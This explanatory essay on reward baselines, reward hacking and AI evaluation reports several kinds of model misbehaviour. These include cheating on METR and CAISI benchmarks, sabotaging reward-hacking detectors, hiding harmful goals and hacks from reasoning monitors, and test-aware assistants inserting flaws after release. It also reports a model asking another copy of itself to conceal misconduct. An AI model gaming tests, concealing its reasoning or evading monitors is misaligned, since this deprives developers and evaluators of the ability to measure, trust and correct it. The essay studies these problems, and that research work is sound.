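Here R is the reward for an answer and π is the probability that the model writes it. The term ∇log π is the direction of change that makes this answer likelier, and E means the average over the answers the model writes. Subtracting a constant b from every reward gives:

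E[(R − b) × ∇log π] = E[R × ∇log π] − b × E[∇log π]

The last average is zero. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability π times its ∇log π, which equals ∇π. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, a change that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely by the same total.

Han and Hu (2026) give this proof in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* and note that b can differ between prompts. A developer could therefore take 2 points off every answer about cooking and 5 off every answer about law without changing what the model learns on average. But the discount must not depend on which answer the model writes, a condition that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives. A discount applied only to padded answers breaks this condition, so it can change the model's behavior.

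Developers routinely subtract a constant from rewards to reduce noise. Suppose the model pads half its answers, and a single parameter, the log-odds of padding, controls how often it pads. With the original rewards, each padded answer pushes the parameter up by 4 and each plain one pushes it down by 3. The average push is only 0.5 upward, which takes many answers to detect. If the developer first subtracts the average reward of 7, every answer, padded or plain, pushes the parameter up by exactly 0.5, so the model learns padding more reliably than before.

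A widely used method called GRPO does this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give its formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In a group of one padded and one plain answer, the padded answer has an advantage of +1 and the plain answer has an advantage of −1. Discounting both scores by 2 leaves these advantages unchanged, because the group average also falls by 2.

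Exceptions can arise when one copy of a model writes the answers and a slightly different copy learns from them. Developers then reweight the answers to correct for the difference, and often cap the weights so that a few answers don't dominate. Han and Hu show that adding a constant to every reward can then shift the gradient. Developers can remove the constant by first subtracting the group's average reward.

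Subtracting a constant from every reward also matters if the developer multiplies the reward by something that varies between answers. Li and colleagues multiply it by a factor that falls with length. If the padded answer has a reward of 8 and a factor of 0.5, and the plain one has a reward of 6 and a factor of 0.75, the results are 4 and 4.5, so training favors the plain answer. If the developer subtracts 2 from both rewards before multiplying, both results are 3 and training no longer favors the plain answer.

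Constants of this kind also arise by accident. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that reward models rated answers from models in their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but this fixed bonus didn't make the reward models easier to exploit.

A common discount also makes no difference when a developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the best, unless the developer has a fixed pass mark that the best version might now miss. A correction for style can lower one model's score more than another's, but this doesn't always change their order. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), such a correction lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and left the ranking unchanged.

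### Four places for a discount

The table compares four ways to allow for the padding. The entries follow from the arithmetic above and are not experimental results.

| Where the discount enters | Rewards for padded and plain answers | Does the trained behavior change? | Through whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader's interpretation after release | 8 and 6 | Not in this model, but perhaps in the next | The developer, if padding now pays less |
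| A constant in the reward | 6 and 4 | No | Nobody |
| Half the weight on the measure | 4 and 3 | Yes, if something else also guides training | The developer, who sets the weight |
| A penalty on detected padding | 6 and 6 | Yes, where detection works | The developer, who sets the penalty |

Training is over by the time someone reads a leaderboard, so the reader's discount can affect only the next model. It does so only if it changes what the developer gains from a high score and the developer then changes the reward. As in the one-period model, a uniform discount shouldn't change that gain, but readers can change it by relying less on the leaderboard or by marking down padded answers in particular.

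Under GRPO, lowering a grader's weight changes what the model learns only if the weight falls relative to some other measure. Halving every reward also halves the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay at +1 and −1 and the model learns to pad just as fast. Suppose the first grader gives the padded answer 2 points more than the plain one, and a second grader, which checks accuracy, gives the plain answer 1 point more. With the first grader at full weight, the padded answer leads by 1 point overall. At half weight the two answers tie, and at any lower weight the plain answer leads.

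The other influence can also be the model's starting point. Developers often penalize a model for drifting away from how it behaved before reinforcement learning. If they don't rescale the rewards as GRPO does, the best policy under the usual form of this penalty satisfies:

odds of padding = starting odds × e^(weight × reward gap / β)

When the drift penalty has strength β = 2 and the model initially pads half its answers, a 2-point scoring advantage for padded answers raises their share to 73 percent. Halving the weight on the score halves that gap, so the share rises only to 62 percent. Subtracting a constant from every score has no effect because it doesn't change the gap, while a penalty on padding that closes the gap keeps the share at 50 percent.

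This formula resembles the one-period model, in which manipulation equals R × w / k. The reward gap corresponds to R, the weight to w, and the drift penalty β to the cost parameter k. The resemblance is only algebraic, because β limits how far the model moves in any direction, useful or not.

Penalizing detected gaming is the most direct remedy, but it works only as well as the detector. If the detector catches half of all padded answers, a 2-point penalty removes only 1 point of the gap on average, and the developer would need a 4-point penalty to close it. If the detector always misses padding that looks like useful explanation, answers with that padding still earn 8, so training will favor them.

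The penalty can also remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that when developers subtract a length penalty from the reward, a model can raise its reward by shortening its answers without improving them. In one of their comparisons, a penalty on long correct answers cut the average answer to a set of math problems from 5,788 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,265, but also lowered accuracy from 87.2 to 60.5 percent. Their own method avoids part of this problem because an answer that earns zero still earns zero when shortened.

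### Where a model in training differs from a manager

A manager inflates earnings on purpose, but training can produce the same pattern without intent. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to weeds that evolve to look like crops because farmers pull out the ones that don't. They also describe researchers who evolved digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except the tests.

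In Stein's model, investors estimate how much managers are borrowing from next year's earnings, and managers know this. Training requires no such estimate. An ordinary reward model applies the same scoring rule however much padding is typical, and the optimizer responds to the scores. The developer may expect the padding and allow for it, but this expectation is not part of training unless the developer builds it in.

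Training can still give a model something like a belief about what its grader accepts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that models trained on a flawed grader learned to predict its verdicts before gaming became frequent. Gaming can also arise without such a belief.

In the one-period model, the agent bears the burden of its own manipulation, which limits how much it manipulates. When an AI model pads an answer, the burden falls entirely on others. Users spend time reading the padding, and the developer or the user pays for the extra computing. Unless the developer includes these burdens in the reward, they don't restrain the padding.

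The company that trains the model is much more like a manager, because it has intentions, can anticipate how readers will treat its scores, and pays for tuning. Signal jamming therefore explains why a company might keep tuning for a benchmark when readers expect it to. The difference in reward is enough to explain why the model pads.

### Models that recognize tests

This changes if a model can recognize tests and acts on that knowledge to reach some goal of its own. Its behavior then depends on what it expects evaluators to conclude, as a manager's does.

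Kovařík and colleagues analyze a company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and releases it only if it finds no security flaws. Users then give it 10,000 tasks. The assistant has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to insert flaws once released. The table gives three versions, with the last column calculated by Bayes' rule.

| A misaligned assistant | Chance of passing every test | Average flaws if released | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
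|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Chooses a rate, but can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

In the middle row, the assistant gains 1 for each flaw after release and nothing otherwise. A higher rate of flaws gains it more if the company releases it but makes release less likely, and the best compromise is a flaw in about one task in 1,000. Testing therefore catches most misaligned assistants and restrains those that pass.

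A misaligned assistant that always recognizes tests behaves perfectly in them, so it gets the same results as an aligned one. The company may expect this, but discounting the results won't help it tell the two apart. This case is closer to Rasmusen's necktie seller, who knows the market is large and holds revenue down to what a small one would produce, than to Holmstrom's managers.

Partial clues about whether an assistant is being tested can also make extra tests useless. Suppose real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that never appears in tests, such as an event too elaborate to stage. A misaligned assistant may do best to behave well until it sees that sign, and it would then pass any number of tests. If instead some tests contain an unmistakable sign that they are tests, the absence of that sign suggests real use. The assistant may then insert flaws whenever the sign is absent,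 and more tests will help to catch it.

The company must also be able to recognize harm. If the assistant can write code that serves its own aims and looks harmless, it will prefer that to honest work, and tests can't detect the difference. Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations and warn against reading the numbers as predictions. But *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test.

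### When the evaluation covers only part of quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive reward hacking from a model with no hidden manipulation and no observer who corrects for it. They adapt a 1991 model by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure.

They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the model responds to the evaluation, and that it has a limited budget of effort. More effort on a dimension always improves it, but with diminishing returns. They also assume that the model behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

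measured dimension: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is the true importance of the dimension, and r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it. The model has partly absorbed the developer's real aims, and λ, between zero and one, is how much its behavior is driven by the evaluation rather than by those aims.

For example, suppose polish and accuracy matter equally, so w is 1 for both, but the evaluation measures only polish, so r is 1 for polish and 0 for accuracy. If λ is 0.5, the weights are 1 for polish and 0.5 for accuracy. Suppose also that quality on each dimension is the square root of effort and the budget is 100 units. The ideal split is 50 and 50, but the model puts 80 into polish and 20 into accuracy. Total quality is about 5 percent lower than with the ideal split.

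Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions get too little effort whenever the solution gives some effort to every dimension, and that total quality falls short of the ideal. The proof is sound, but much of the conclusion is built into the weights, because they assume that the evaluation pulls the model away from whatever it doesn't measure. They credit Holmström and Milgrom with the general result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers a similar explanation, in which the reward compresses a complicated objective into a simpler measure.

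Their main addition is a distortion index, the model's weight on a dimension divided by that dimension's true importance. They argue that developers can calculate it before release because they can inspect a reward model in a way that employers can't inspect a boss's judgment. In the example, the index is 1 for polish and 0.5 for accuracy, correctly identifying accuracy as the neglected dimension.

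However, they state that a measured dimension gets too much effort only if its index is above 1, and the example contradicts this. Polish has an index of exactly 1 and gets 80 units instead of 50. Even if r falls to 0.8, which lowers the index to 0.9, polish still gets 76. Effort depends on how the weights compare, so developers should compare the index across dimensions and ignore the cutoff. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, offers software based on the index, but its scale is roughly the reverse of Wang and Huang's. A high value there marks a dimension that the evaluation covers poorly.

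Signal jamming can occur when quality has only one dimension, a case that Wang and Huang exclude. In their model nobody estimates quality, so there is no conjecture to correct. Effort spent on polish is also real work, although some of it would be better spent on accuracy.

Some remedies still have similar effects in the two models. Adding a constant to the evaluation has no effect in either, because only r, the reward for improving, enters the weights. Halving r in the example cuts the effort on polish from 80 to 69, much as a lower signal weight reduces manipulation. Measuring accuracy as well, with r equal to 1, restores the ideal split.

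Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as models use more tools, because each pair of tools that interacts adds a dimension to evaluate. If a tenth of pairs interact, 10 tools give about 15 dimensions and 100 tools give about 595. An evaluator who adds one check per tool would cover 69 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 17 percent with 100.

Their model doesn't support their conclusion that reward hacking grows more severe as coverage falls. If the example had 100 equally important dimensions and the evaluation still measured only polish, the loss of quality would fall from 5 percent to about half a percent, because polish would take only about 4 percent of all effort. Low coverage is more dangerous if the evaluation drives nearly all of the model's behavior, or if the unmeasured dimensions include rare but disastrous mistakes, which a simple sum of qualities doesn't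 represent well.

Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable model would put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Evaluators would then have to allow for the model manipulating what they measure as well as neglecting what they don't.

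## What happens to models whose gaming evaluators expect

Evaluators already expect some models to manipulate their tests, but have found it hard to correct for. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR looked for cheating and had a standard way to score it, but didn't get a result it trusted.

### One model with three scores

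METR's main measure is the time horizon. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about two hours. This is not how long the model itself can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR uses more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then fits a curve to show how success declines as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

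METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

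An invented example shows how the scoring rule can matter this much. Suppose a model tries 100 one-hour tasks and 100 eight-hour tasks. It honestly solves 80 of the short ones and 55 of the long ones, cheats on 5 short ones and 20 long ones, and fails the rest. Suppose also that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount.

| How cheating counts | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | Time horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
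|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 80% | 55% | 11 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Not at all | 84% | 69% | 51 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 85% | 75% | 290 hours | More than 270 hours |

Counting the cheating as success changes the category of only one attempt in eight, but it raises the time horizon about 25-fold. The curve becomes higher and flatter, so it crosses 50 percent far beyond the longest task in the test. Leaving the cheating out had a further disadvantage in METR's data, because it removed every attempt at several of the most informative long tasks.

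In the one-period model, an observer who sees the manipulation can subtract it and recover the signal an honest agent would have sent. METR could identify cheating attempts, but it didn't know what the model would have done without cheating, because the model had cheated instead of making an honest attempt. If half of the cheating attempts in the example would have succeeded without cheating, the right answer is about 32 hours.

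Each scoring rule rests on a different assumption about those missing attempts. Counting them as failures would be right if the model cheated only when it was stuck. Counting them as successes would be right if it cheated only to save time on tasks it could have done. Leaving them out would be right if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. In the formula for reading a letter, this amounts to giving the signal very little weight and staying close to the prior mean. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns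 readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The test had seemed fairly stable. When METR (2026) introduced the current version in January, it estimated new time horizons for 14 models, and most fell within the old margins of error. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an AI-generated article, gives an earlier OpenAI model a time horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. Those figures differ by a factor of about 2, compared with 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

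METR in effect applied three discounts to the same recorded attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison therefore shows how uncertain the right discount can be, but not whether the model would have cheated less if it or its developer had expected a different discount.

METR has since changed the test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

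Longer tasks let METR measure high time horizons with less extrapolation. Human judges avoid the flaws of automatic grading, though a model might still influence them through presentation, as some did with voters on Chatbot Arena. With either method, evaluators still can't tell how well a model that cheated would have done without cheating.

### How often government testers found cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found much lower rates in its earlier tests. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of those tests for successful cheating. They distinguished models that got hold of the answer from models that satisfied the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

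| Benchmark | What it tests | Attempts that succeeded through cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Computer security exercises | 0.3% (found the answer) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 0.1% (found the answer) and 0.2% (satisfied the grader) |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Exploiting known security flaws | 4.8% (satisfied the grader) |

The figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. They also aren't comparable with METR's results, because CAISI used different tasks and counted only successful cheating.

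An evaluator could ignore cheating at these rates on the first two benchmarks for most purposes, but a rate of 4.8 percent can matter a great deal. Suppose two models each score 40 percent, but one earned 4.8 points by cheating and the other earned none. The first solved only 35.2 percent of the tasks as intended. Subtracting the average of 2.4 points from both scores leaves them tied, although the second model is better at the intended task. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in its background page to the same work that loopholes effectively penalize models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

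An evaluator therefore needs to know how cheating varies between models. The same page describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly, so any success had to be cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If this also holds on ordinary benchmarks, cheating will tend to exaggerate real differences between models rather than reverse them. But impossible tasks may provoke more cheating than difficult ones.

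Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to review the records, close loopholes, state the rules clearly and agree on common standards for each benchmark. They don't suggest subtracting an expected amount of cheating from every score. Their measures make manipulation easier to see or harder to do. Scale AI, for example, found that performance fell by about 15 percent when it blocked models from a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. The drop shows roughly how much access to the site had contributed to the scores, and the block also removed that opportunity to cheat.

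CAISI's figures could help an evaluator choose a discount, but they don't show how a model or its developer would respond to one. CAISI searched old records, so nobody knew about the correction when the models took the tests.

### Whether gaming reaches ordinary use

Cheating on a test matters more if the model behaves similarly when someone relies on its work, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did. OpenAI examined its employees' real coding tasks and found that in about 1 in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, a programmer who gave the model 20 tasks a day would see such a case about once every 20 working days. OpenAI's examples, as reported by Transformer, include sending sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

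OpenAI described the absolute rate as low, though higher than in earlier models. It blamed the model's eagerness to finish tasks and its habit of assuming that it may do whatever the user hasn't forbidden. These habits could also lead the model to cheat on a test without knowing it was being tested, so this evidence fits a general tendency to cut corners at least as well as it fits an attempt to impress an evaluator.

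*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, tested more directly whether learning to game a reward can cause other misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks.

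When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning included harmful aims in about half of cases, and it gave a harmless answer to hide them. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently, which an evaluator who tested only conversations would have missed.

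The spread didn't depend only on how much the model cheated. In another version, the researchers told the model in the training prompt that it was allowed to exploit the grader. It still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its other misconduct was 75 to 90 percent lower. The proposed explanation is that a model learns something general about breaking rules only when its cheating is against the rules, much as someone who bluffs at poker needn't be dishonest elsewhere.

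Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of an evaluator who expects gaming, because the prompt told the model that the developer accepted it. The model still gamed the tasks, as one would expect, since the reward for doing so hadn't changed. But the experiment didn't vary any discount on the scores. The researchers also chose tasks for their flaws, so the experiment shows that gaming can spread to other misconduct but doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial models.

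### When training penalizes the admission

Evaluators often look for gaming in a model's written reasoning, where it works through a problem before answering. If training penalizes what the model writes there, the reasoning can become a manipulated signal too.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty intended to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Its results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention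 rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A correction that was once accurate can go wrong. For example, suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, which is consistent with the features of its solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |
| Total inferred with the original correction | 100 | 90 |

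An evaluator who knew at the start that the reasoning revealed 88.8 percent of hacks could divide the number of hacks it mentioned by 0.888 and get the right total. If the evaluator applied the same correction at the end, they would conclude that hacking had fallen by 10 percent when it had risen by 26 percent. An evaluator who only counted suspicious words would conclude that it had fallen by 61 percent.

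In a comparable run after Google stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though it is only one comparison. The experiment didn't test a discount, but it does show that someone who relies on written reasoning needs a second source, such as the solutions themselves, to find out when a correction is out of date.

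Penalties on reasoning can work at first. *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini and found that a second AI model detected reward hacking much better when it read the reasoning as well as the actions. When this monitor was included in the reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved models, but heavier training taught them to hide their intentions while they continued to hack. As with padding in the previous section, the penalty helps only while the detector works, and here the training itself can make the detector fail.

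Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning reveals. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but that nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. Such control is a form of gaming ability, and an evaluator who doesn't know how much of it each model has may trust one model's reasoning too much and another's too little.

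### Measuring whether models recognize tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario a model is working on. For example, a model that receives an email from a customer might consider whether the customer exists. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. It says that metagaming does no harm in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring. It also says that metagaming may stop appearing in the model's written reasoning as training continues.

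This makes it hard to interpret a drop in how often a model mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, found that it mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model might notice tests less often, or it might notice them without saying so. OpenAI acknowledges the second possibility in its report on the model, according to Transformer. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment, so the model still noticed at least some tests.

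In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They tested 11 reasoning models from six families on more than 1,000 invented scenarios. The scenarios never mention a test, and most require complex reasoning, which should make it harder for a model to hide what it is considering. They assessed the answers and the reasoning with separate checklists. The share of cases with signs of risky behavior, such as deception or deliberate manipulation of a safety test, ranged from 14.45 to 72.72 percent across models.

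Newer models did much better than older ones from the same family. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that newer models may increasingly recognize tests and adapt to them, but better training could also explain the improvement. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to vary whether a model thinks it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

*Why do models task game* comes closer to this. It found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight causally influenced whether it would game a task. Its beliefs about how capable the grader was, and about whether partial success would earn points, also mattered. The model therefore gamed at least partly in response to what it believed about oversight and grading, much as agents in signal-jamming theory respond to the chance of detection and to how much the reward rises with the signal.

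But none of these three beliefs is about a discount of the same size for everyone. To test how models respond to one, researchers could tell one group of models that the grader will take 10 points off every score, and another group that the grader will give each score half its usual weight in a decision that also depends on other evidence. If the models respond like the agent in the one-period model, the first message should make no difference and the second should reduce gaming. The experiment would test only how models respond to information about a discount, since subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves training unchanged.

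Evaluators have begun to adjust their conclusions to account for models recognizing when they are being tested. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes better automatic monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. METR has also started exploring how to measure whether models can work out how to tamper with an evaluation.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behavior, which suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more worried that they had learned to avoid detection.

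Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a new model misbehaves openly, a 30 percent chance that it behaves well and a 10 percent chance that it misbehaves but hides it perfectly. A clean record rules out open misbehavior, which raises both the chance of good behavior, to 75 percent, and the chance of perfect concealment, the worst case, to 25 percent.

The reassurance depends on the assumption that a model that cheats openly can't also hide something more serious. GPT-5.6 Sol's record makes this less certain, because in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR's confidence also relied on OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, a kind of training that made Google's small model less open.

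### Evidence that repairs work

Some of this evidence supports a more optimistic view. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats on a test. A model that often cheats on hard tasks with an automatic grader may rarely have a reason to cheat when it helps someone edit a document. The serious behavior that OpenAI found in real coding tasks occurred in only 1 in 400 of them.

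Developers can also remove some gaming by repairing the reward. In the Anthropic study, preventing the reward hacking also prevented most of the accompanying misconduct. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI seems to have made great progress on a related problem, in which models go beyond their assigned limits when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2 percent of cases in OpenAI's test without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.0 percent.

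A fall this large is hard to attribute to chance, but a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out a low true rate. Even no cases in 300 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent. It is harder to tell whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits in general or has learned to recognize this kind of test. A successful repair would produce this result, but METR said this kind of improvement could increase its concern. Because OpenAI compared two different models, the result also can't show whether a change in how anyone read the scores contributed.

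Data from ordinary use can help answer this. OpenAI takes real conversations that users had with an earlier model and has the new model respond. These conversations contain fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios do, so a model that behaves well only in tests would have more trouble telling when it is being tested. Finding little misconduct in both these conversations and deliberate tests would be much better evidence of a real improvement than good test results alone. Both methods would still miss any misconduct that the people or monitors checking the answers didn't recognize.
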